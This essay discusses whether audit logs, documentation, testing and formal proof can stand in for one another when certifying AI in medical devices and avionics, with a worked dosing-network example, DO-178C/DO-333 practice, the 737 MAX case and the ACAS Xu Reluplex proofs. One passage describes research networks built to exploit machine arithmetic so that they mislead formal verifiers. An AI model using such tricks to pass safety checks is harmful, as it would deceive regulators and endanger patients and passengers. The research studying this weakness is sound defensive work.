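# Can Audit Records and Documentation Replace Formal Verification of AI in Aviation and Medicine?

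## What a record, an explanation, a test and a proof each show

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft or a hospital can use a new medical device, a regulator has to accept evidence that the product is safe enough. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft, and independent bodies appointed by the member states assess the riskier medical devices. Companies now submit products that contain AI, usually a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers a computer fitted to data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Reviewers cannot tell what such a program will do by reading it line by line, so the usual inspection of design and code gives them much weaker evidence that the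 product is safe.

Evidence about an AI system ranges from written records to mathematical proof. Records are fairly cheap to produce, and laws increasingly require them. Proof, which engineers call formal verification, is much stronger on the points it covers but is hard to obtain for a large network. Most approvals rely on testing and, in medicine, on clinical studies. Whether good records could replace proof depends on what each kind of evidence establishes, and a very small example can show the differences.

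### A dosing network with a fault

Suppose that a device takes a reading x from a patient and computes a dose. Readings run from 4 to 20, and the dose must never exceed 10. The device and its numbers are invented. Its network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x − 6) − ReLU(x − 14) + 50 · ReLU(x − 19.9)

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Up to a reading of 6, all three terms are zero and the patient gets no dose. From 6 to 14, the dose rises by one unit for each unit of reading. From 14 to 19.9, the second term cancels any further rise, so the dose stays at 8. Above 19.9, the third term raises the dose steeply, past 10 at a reading of 19.94 and to 13 at a reading of 20. A real network has thousands or millions of such terms, and nobody would spot the bad one by looking.

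The requirement that the dose stay at or below 10 for every reading from 4 to 20 is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It defines a property and a range of inputs. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that safety claims need both because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

| Evidence | Question | When people produce it | Inputs it covers |
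|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | What did the system do? | During use | Those that occurred |
| Technical documentation | How did the developer design, train, test and change the system? | Before use, with updates afterwards | None directly; it describes work, including any tests |
| Explanation | Why did the system give this output? | Usually during use, with the output | One input, or a general tendency |
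| Testing | Does the system behave correctly on these inputs? | Mostly before use | Those the tester tried and, by statistical inference, others from the same source |
| Formal verification | Can the system break its specification anywhere in the stated range? | Usually before use | Every input in the range |

### Records and explanations

An audit log records a system's inputs, outputs, software version and events as it runs. Suppose the hospital's log for the dosing device holds 10,000 readings, all below 19.9, and no dose above 8. Every entry is true. An inspector can establish from the log what each patient received and which software version was running. The log contains nothing about readings near 20, because no patient has had one yet. When a patient does, the log will accurately record a dose of 13, but only after the patient has received it.

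Technical documentation is the file that developers keep for a regulator or auditor, describing how they designed, trained, tested and changed a system. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires both this file and the log for systems it classes as high-risk. Recital 71 of the Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, lists the contents of the file: the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, the processes for training, testing and validation, and the documents on risk management. Under the recital, authorities should be able to trace what happened, check compliance and monitor the system once it is on the market. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) adds the investigation of incidents. These are good reasons to keep records, but records can serve all of them without showing that the system cannot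 fail. Keeping a log also doesn't ensure that anybody is watching the system, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act treats logging and human oversight during use as separate duties.

A complete file on the dosing network would contain the formula, including its third term, so the fault would already be in the documentation. But someone would still have to work out, by testing or proof, what the formula does at a reading of 20. Documentation often makes these stronger kinds of evidence possible, because an outsider cannot test a system or prove anything about it without access to it or a description of it.

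This is close to what specialists call auditability, which is the extent to which an outsider can use logs, documents and access to check what a system did and whether it met its requirements. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from explainability. An auditor can assess a system against a standard even when nobody can explain its inner workings, provided the documents, data trail and logs are in order. They also report that these records are often not in order, because developers who move quickly between projects regard documentation as slow and optional.

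An explanation is an account, meant for a person, of why a system gave a particular output. For the dosing network, "high reading, high dose" is a truthful explanation because the dose never falls as the reading rises. But a doctor would see the same words beside a safe dose of 8 and a dangerous dose of 13, so the explanation doesn't help the doctor tell them apart. Explanations can also fail to match the actual computation, a problem that arises with clinical decision software.

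### Tests and proofs

A tester chooses inputs, runs the system and compares the outputs with the requirement. Unlike the hospital's log, a test plan can include readings that no patient has had, but the result depends heavily on which readings the tester chooses. The faulty strip, from 19.94 to 20, is 0.06 wide in a range that is 16 wide. Readings picked uniformly at random from the range will land in it about once in 270 tries, so 10,000 such tests would almost certainly expose the fault. So would a single test at the top of the range, which is a standard place to look. Ten thousand tests that imitate the readings of past patients would all pass, just as the logged cases did. A fault can also be much narrower. If the strip were a thousand times thinner and somewhere in the middle of the range, random tests would hit it about once in 267,000 tries.

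Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification for every input in a stated range. Engineers give the network and the limit of 10 to a verifier, a program that searches for either a proof or a counterexample, and it returns x = 20 with a dose of 13. They remove the third term. What remains is ReLU(x − 6) − ReLU(x − 14), and here the proof is short enough to do by hand:

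- If x is at most 6, both terms are zero and the dose is 0.
- If x is above 6 and at most 14, the first term is x − 6 and the second is zero, so the dose is x − 6, which is at most 8.
- If x is above 14, the dose is (x − 6) − (x − 14), which is exactly 8.

Every reading, including those nobody tried, falls under one of these cases, so the dose never exceeds 8. Two ReLUs needed only three cases, but the number can double with each added ReLU, so verifiers for real networks need more efficient methods than listing every case.

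The proof does not establish that 10 is the right limit or that the sensor reading is accurate. If the right maximum for a frail patient is 5, the repaired network overdoses that patient at every reading above 11, and the proof is still valid. If the sensor reports 14 when the true value is 7, a patient who should get 1 unit gets 8, which is still within the limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, regarded this as the more fundamental of two problems with proofs. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. Engineers in other fields allow for such mismatches by adding a margin, such as using a stronger beam than the calculation requires. A margin is rarely possible in software, because software fails on particular combinations of events rather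 than under excessive load. The less fundamental problem is that proofs can contain mistakes, which Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce.

The description can also differ from the product in how the computer does arithmetic. Verifiers may analyse a network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers and may add them in a different order. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit such details of the machine they run on, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. A hospital that relies on a proof therefore still needs tests of the device as installed. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) argues more generally that only testing can validate engineers' understanding of the real world, which includes the people who operate the system.

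### What regulators mean by verification and validation

Regulators use "verification" to mean something much broader than proof. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality System Regulation*, which governed American device makers until February 2026, defined it as confirmation by "objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The present rule, in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), takes its definitions from international standards, including ISO 9000, the general vocabulary of quality management, and the wording is nearly the same. Electropedia's *verification* (2015), based on an earlier edition of ISO 9000, adds a note that verifying a design means applying "tests and appraisals" to it. Both a proof and a test report would count as objective evidence, so a manufacturer could correctly say it had verified the dosing software after testing it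 on twenty readings, none of them near 20.

Validation is evidence that a product serves its intended use. For the dosing device, it would probably mean a clinical study of whether patients who receive these doses do well. The repaired network satisfies its specification but could still fail validation if 10 turned out to be the wrong limit. Validation will always depend partly on judgement because, as *Verification and Validation (V&V)* observes, the notion of what software is intended to do is informal and has to remain partly so, however carefully engineers write their requirements.

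AI developers often use "validation" in a third sense, to mean tuning a model during training. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices, the FDA asks them to avoid this usage because a reader could mistake routine tuning for evidence about patients. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

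### How much testing a rare failure demands

A system that passes every test can still fail. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is very nearly 3/n, for large n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For example, a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%.

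The rule gives an overdose rate of at most 3 in 10,000 for the hospital's log. This limit holds only if the readings are independent and future readings come from the same mix of patients as past ones. Several readings from one patient are not independent. A new ward with sicker patients would change the mix, and the limit would no longer hold.

The bound is also a best case, because it assumes that no test fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the number of random tests needed to estimate a failure rate to within a chosen margin. If the true rate is half the permitted rate, and the margin is small enough to show that the true rate is below the permitted one, the formula gives about 7.7 divided by the permitted rate, at 95% confidence. For a permitted rate of one failure in 10,000, that would be about 77,000 tests, compared with 30,000 if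 every test passed.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation for a system that runs continuously. To show a rate of at most one failure per billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. One per billion hours is the figure usually quoted for catastrophic failure conditions in civil transport aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one critical system each would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

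In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined ways engineers might hope to avoid such long testing times. It used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one unit on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years.

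Some hoped to repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a real program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Others hoped to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and their failures were independent, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson had tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and rejected it at the 99% confidence level. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

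Testing is more practical for systems that take inputs less often. A flight control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so nobody can test it much faster than it flies. For a system that takes one input a day, Butler and Finelli's expected test time drops to 1.32 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warned that slow systems usually need longer per test than that. Even so, a device that doses a patient once a day is much easier to test to a demanding standard than a flight computer.

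Technical documentation is mostly evidence of the development process, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good process could make up the shortfall. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n attempts, an observer who started with no opinion about the method should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so there is a one in twelve chance that the next product will miss the target. Similarly, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure.

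Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after some twenty years and found the message still valid. They denied having set any fixed numerical limit to what testing can show. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but such tests leave doubt about the simulator and the "test oracle", the means of deciding whether each output was right. They also complained that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

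### Assurance levels and means of compliance

Aviation deals with the problem by grading the work that goes into software rather than measuring its failure rate. Each piece of software gets an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level sets how rigorous the developer has to be. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for Level A (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*). The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development work because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

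Critics have found this unsatisfying. Littlewood and Strigini said, roughly, that under the previous edition, DO-178B, regulators required a very low failure probability that nobody could demonstrate, so they accepted another, insufficient method instead. Defenders of the standard argued that if nobody can measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours, certifying without that measurement is the right policy. Littlewood and Strigini replied that one still has to argue about which practices lead to fewer accidents. That seems correct, but there is little evidence to settle the question.

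Their 2014 paper proposes an explanation of the levels, in which work towards the objectives raises confidence that the software has no faults. Fault-free software does not fail however long it runs, so if an assessor is justified in being 99% confident that a program is free of faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, over one flight or over the life of a fleet. Earlier operation without failure, such as in flight tests, then helps with the remaining 1% chance that the program has faults. On this view a proof is particularly valuable because it can rule out a whole class of faults at once, which no feasible amount of testing does, though the 99% is still a judgement.

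DO-178C is also a means of compliance, a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a legal requirement. The law states the requirement in general terms, and the accepted method sets out specific steps for meeting it. A company can usually propose another method. The FDA's draft guidance, for example, permits an alternative approach "if it satisfies the requirements of the applicable statutes and regulations".

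### Three meanings of "substitute"

With that kind of permission, one piece of evidence can legally substitute for another because the regulator accepts it instead. This does not make the two equally informative. A regulator might approve the dosing device based on a test report and a well-kept file, perhaps because the device replaces something worse, but the fault above 19.94 would still be there.

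Substitution can also mean that one kind of evidence is as strong as another on the same question. Tests can sometimes match a proof. If the sensor could report only whole numbers, there would be 17 possible readings from 4 to 20, and testing all 17 would be as strong as a proof. A log in which all 17 had occurred would be equally strong, provided that the software had not changed and the dose depended on nothing else. A network that takes in a camera image has far too many possible inputs for tests or logs to come close to covering them all.

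In practice, one kind of evidence is also useful when the other is unavailable. A clinical study can show whether 10 is the right limit, but no theorem about f can. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and information integrity, makes a similar distinction for regulation in general. Formal methods can provide machine-checkable evidence that a product meets a precisely stated technical obligation, but not the evidence about organisation, procedure and human governance that regulators also want. For some questions, a plain log is the best evidence available. If the device recorded a reading of 14 for a patient whose blood test that morning gave 7, comparing the two would show that the sensor was wrong.

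## Ordinary flight software: where proof is accepted in place of testing

Aviation regulators already let companies replace some tests with mathematical proof, under an optional formal methods supplement to the DO-178C standard. The supplement was written for conventional software, in which somebody intended every instruction.

### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C names the main steps of software development and sets objectives for each, but leaves the choice of process to the company. Engineers begin with what the aircraft system has to do and write high-level requirements for its software. From these they derive a software architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013)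 gives an example of each kind of requirement. A high-level requirement might be that the program never enters a certain error state, and a low-level one that a particular function computes certain outputs from certain inputs.

Engineers check the result of each step against the step before it. They also record traceability, the links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An assessor can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that have no test and code that serves no requirement.

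The checks are reviews (in which people read and judge the work), repeatable analyses, and tests. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, explains that every test has to come from a requirement, and that the tests must include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. Engineers then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have exercised. Code that no test reached may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

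At level A, the most demanding, the tests must achieve 100% "modified condition/decision coverage", or MC/DC. Under this criterion, the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose that a warning should sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either low or has its flaps set for landing:

warning = gear up AND (low OR landing flaps)

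Four tests are enough:

| Test | Gear up | Low | Landing flaps | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, and the outcome changes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for height, and of tests 3 and 4 for the flaps. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, out of 2ⁿ possible combinations. For 30 conditions, that is at least 31 tests instead of about a billion.

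Using fewer tests can let errors through. If the programmer mistakenly wrote "either low or landing flaps, but not both", the code would still pass all four tests with 100% coverage. But it would give no warning when the gear is up, the aircraft is low and the flaps are set for landing, which is when the crew most needs one. A careful tester would probably try that combination anyway, but MC/DC doesn't require it. An attempt to prove that the code matches the requirement would fail because of this error.

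Even so, DO-178C does not require a proof at any level. A company can certify even level A software, the most critical, with reviews, tests and coverage alone. Souyris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Airbus, say the standard emphasizes a disciplined process because the older checking methods could not prove the absence of errors.

An assessor sees most of this work as documents: plans, trace tables, review records, test results and coverage reports. These documents record the evidence but cannot replace the work they describe. A trace table that links a requirement to a test is of little use if the test was badly chosen or never run. Traceability and coverage are also much less meaningful for a neural network, because no single parameter implements a particular requirement.

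For conventional code, the process has a good record. Moy and Ledinot reported in 2013 that, since the previous edition, DO-178B, came out in 1992, no death had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. The process is also expensive, as projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

### What the supplement allows

The supplement, DO-333, appeared with DO-178C at the end of 2011. A developer may use formal methods for a few of the standard's objectives or as the main evidence for many of them. Some of the supplement's authors came from companies that wanted to use it. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who described the drafting group's work, were from an engine-controls company, Airbus, NASA and the French aerospace laboratory Onera.

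DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model, meaning one with a mathematically exact meaning, combined with a formal analysis of it. It recognises three families of analysis:

- Deductive methods, such as theorem proving, derive the required property step by step from the program's logic.
- Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach.
- Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with safe approximations, such as ranges, and follows them through the program.

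The analysis must be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it is false. A sound tool may still raise false alarms. For example, a tool that tracks ranges may warn of a division by zero that can't happen. An engineer then has to waste time investigating, but false alarms don't hide errors. The developer also has to identify and justify every assumption behind a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

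A tool that replaces a human check must itself be shown to work, a process the industry calls qualification. Souyris and colleagues describe this as running the tool on representative cases and checking that it gives the expected results, so confidence in the proofs rests partly on ordinary testing of the prover. Airbus had qualified three of its tools this way. Such qualifications were rare elsewhere, and between 2014 and 2016 NASA paid for simulated qualifications of two other formal tools to find out whether the process was feasible.

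Structural coverage has no direct equivalent for a proof, since a proof doesn't run the code. DO-333 replaces it with four other checks. The developer must show that:

- each requirement has a complete proof, with its assumptions justified;
- the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output;
- the code contains no unintended dependence of outputs on inputs;
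- the code contains nothing that the requirements don't call for.

The second check would catch a failure to specify what a warning system does when the aircraft is low with its gear up, but not a requirement to sound the wrong warning. Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods cannot find all missing requirements. For the fourth check, DO-333 requires human review or some other non-formal analysis, because no practical tool can find all such code without producing too many false alarms.

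Developers always have to do some testing on the target computer. Most proofs concern the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's translation of it, so developers have to show that the translation preserves what they proved. They can examine the compiler's output or use a compiler that is itself proved correct. They also have to run the software on the real hardware to check that the two work together. Souyris and colleagues add that a new aircraft often has new flight computers, and the large test campaigns for the software also expose defects in the hardware, a benefit that would be lost if the tests were cut too far.

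### Airbus, Dassault and NASA

In 2002, before the supplement existed, Airbus began using what it calls unit proof in place of some unit tests. In a unit test, engineers run one small function at a time on chosen inputs. DO-178B had no provision for replacing these tests with proof, so Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative means of compliance. Moy and Ledinot report that proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

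In unit proof, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract. It states what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. Once a programmer has written the function in the language C, a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give an example from a real driver that moves data between parts of a computer. The function reports whether a transfer has finished, and its contract is short:

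- Read the hardware's status register exactly once.
- If the "busy" bit is set, return "busy".
- If the "busy" bit is clear and the "error" bit is set, return "error".
- If both bits are clear, return "OK".

The proof covers all of the 32-bit register's possible values, about 4.3 billion. It also covers the number of reads, which matters because the hardware may change the register between reads. But the proof relies on the engineers' description of what each bit means. If they had misread the data sheet and used the wrong bit in both the contract and the code, the proof would still succeed. A test on the real device could expose the mistake.

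Airbus did not prove whole programs in this way. Its high-level requirements remained in ordinary language, so engineers still tested timing, hardware behaviour and how the functions worked together. Airbus used other formal tools to check narrower properties of complete programs. One computes an upper limit on how long a task can take, and another, Astrée, looks for run-time errors such as numbers too large for the computer to store. Astrée had analysed programs of 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms, but only after its developers specialised it for one family of control software.

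The business jet maker Dassault used proof experimentally on the flight control software of its Falcon aircraft, to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred conditions the software relies on. A tool that tracks ranges of values proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, as did checking the same conditions by hand, but engineers had to repeat the manual check for every release. Proof therefore saved roughly a person-month on each release after the first. It replaced human analysis, since Dassault had judged tests of these conditions too costly and inconclusive.

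Airbus's reported savings also came largely from maintenance. By 2018, verification accounted for about 70% of its avionics software costs, and the company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. On two medium-sized projects, Brahmi and colleagues found that unit proof could verify about 90% of the code, and the rest went through unit tests. About 90% of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied the "loop invariants", statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. The team expected a productivity gain of 50%, short of the target, and had no firm measurements yet. The figures are also Airbus's own, and independent ones would be more convincing. Still, Airbus planned to use the process on all new projects, which suggests that it believed them.

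Proof also removed some of the paperwork. Airbus no longer asks people to review a proved function's source code against its low-level requirements, because the proof already shows that the code meets them for every input.

In 2012, NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, to make such evidence easier for other companies to prepare. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a common example, a flight guidance system with two channels. Each case study shows which of DO-178C's verification objectives its evidence could satisfy. They are worked examples for applicants and regulators, not a complete certification, so they are more useful for judging whether the method is feasible than for estimating its cost on a real aircraft. Rockwell Collins already had experience with model checking.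 *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes a translator that turns the design models engineers already use into input for model checkers, along with three applications to industrial systems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Moy and Ledinot observed that errors found in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code. Five years later, the 737 MAX became the worst example of this in civil aviation.

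The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and it could act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

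The FAA's documents did not reflect these changes. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the later change, the report found. FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the change. That group, which was responsible for training requirements, deleted MCAS from its report, and the pilots' manuals also omitted it.

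On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The flight recorder showed that the left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly brought it back up before handing over to the first officer, who could not keep it up. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew had switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, but they left this out of their maintenance log entry. The flight recorder held accurate data on the fault from that flight, but nobody had looked at it before the aircraft took off again.

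After the crash, investigators had the data within days. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the stabiliser motor, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the motor but were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020 with software that compares both sensors and acts only once for each high-angle event.

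Even a valid proof that the MCAS code met its requirement would not have prevented either accident. In simplified form, the requirement was that the software move the stabiliser nose-down if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle was above a threshold. The software did this, and a verifier would have confirmed that it did so for every possible reading, including false ones.

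A proof could have helped if the specification had been different. If Boeing had required that no single faulty sensor could make the software repeatedly push the nose down against the pilot, a verifier would quickly have found a counterexample in which one sensor read too high and the other read correctly. But someone first had to see the need for that requirement. Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that this assumption was wrong, although it was consistent with industry guidelines, and that it had made relying on one sensor seem acceptable. No analysis of the code could have tested the assumption, because it was about how people would respond in a cockpit full of alarms. The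 NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, had been concerned as early as 2006 that safety assessments of critical systems left out failures in how people and machines interact.

### The duty to disclose

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires companies that seek or hold a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft design, for a large airliner to give the FAA "safety critical information". The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, a notice signed in March 2026, reproduces the list. Several items read like a description of MCAS:

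- the design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew;
- any failure that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic result;
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
- the safety assessments of these systems.

The list also covers autopilots and automatic throttles. Its first item depends on what a system does, not how engineers built it, so it would apply equally to a neural network that could change the flight path.

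Companies must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The FAA interprets this to include anything that might undermine an assumption behind the certification. A company does not have to report speculative changes, but it should report a change once it is more likely than not to happen. Extending MCAS to low speeds would clearly have qualified as a reportable change.

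Nearly six years after the Act, its implementation is still provisional. The FAA issued its first interim notice in November 2023, when it was starting work on a binding rule, and that work was still under way according to the 2026 notice. The notices do not have the force of law, and according to them, companies already supply this information under existing rules, though not always labelled as safety critical. If so, the main gain is that reviewers can find it more easily. That is useful, because the engineers who needed to know about a change had missed it. The duty addresses a failure of documentation, but it is harder to say whether the FAA would have recognised the danger of relying on one sensor if it had received the full description.

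### Proofs written by AI

Proving whole programs correct has mostly taken too much work to be practical. The best-known exception is seL4, a small operating system core. Its developers reported in 2009 that it took about 20 person-years to produce and prove some 8,700 lines of C. AI is now reducing that work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications, asking for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's tools fill in much of the proof automatically, while Lean requires the author to supply more of it. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These tasks were much smaller than a flight control program, but models have improved a great deal since.

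Airbus's figures suggest that the savings would come from automating two jobs its engineers still did: writing loop invariants and guiding the tenth or so of proofs that did not run automatically. Language models can attempt both. Their mistakes would not endanger anyone, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker would still need qualification, and the software would still need tests on the target computer.

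The specification still matters, because a model can easily satisfy a weak one. If an engineer specifies only that the landing-gear warning must stay silent when the gear is down, a program that never sounds the warning meets the specification. Models can also write specifications. In *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the best model tested wrote a correct and complete one for 51% of 189 small programming tasks. Newer models would surely do better, but the researchers could compute that score only because people had already written down what each program was supposed to do.

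Aircraft designers have no answer key for checking whether their requirements are right. An AI model might well have suggested asking what MCAS would do with a broken sensor, and a company would be foolish not to use that help. But someone would still have to use simulator trials and accident reports to decide how quickly a startled crew can be expected to react, before anyone could write a requirement and prove that the software meets it.

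## Collision avoidance networks: what has been proved about them

The standard test case for proofs about neural networks is a set of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The networks are small, and their inputs are plain measurements such as distance and speed. Engineers also had a table of the right answers before anyone trained a network, so they could check the networks against it.

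### Why engineers wanted a network

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is its intended successor, with one version for airliners (ACAS Xa) and another for uncrewed aircraft (ACAS Xu) that can also advise turns. Engineers designed it using an optimisation program that scores every possible piece of advice in every situation on a large grid, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the resulting table and picks the advice with the best score.

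The table's size is a problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the program's raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. The table for ACAS Xu's turns still exceeds 2 GB after thinning by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory. A network needs far less space because it stores a formula that approximates the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 networks that could replace the 2 GB table and take up less than 3 MB in total.

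No such network appears to be in certified service. The 45 networks were an early prototype, and the ones researchers often use now, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, are simplified open-source imitations of ACAS X. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center were still working out how a company might certify one. They cite machine-learning systems that fit conventional aviation processes up to assurance level C, but warn that wrong advice from a collision avoidance system could be catastrophic.

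### The 2017 proofs

Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advice (five kinds) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. These pass through six layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The network then outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

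Developers of the earlier tables had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that such testing was not enough for a network, which could behave incorrectly between the tested points. They built a new verifier, Reluplex, because existing ones could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that breaks the property. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily, and repairs the violations one at a time. If the same ReLU needs repair five times, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the ReLU passes its input through and another where it outputs zero. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input can break the property, so the property is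 proved. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs to reach a result.

The team tried ten properties, including these three:

- If the intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether.
- If the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (about 17 km) and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about 110 hours, and ran out of time on the other four.
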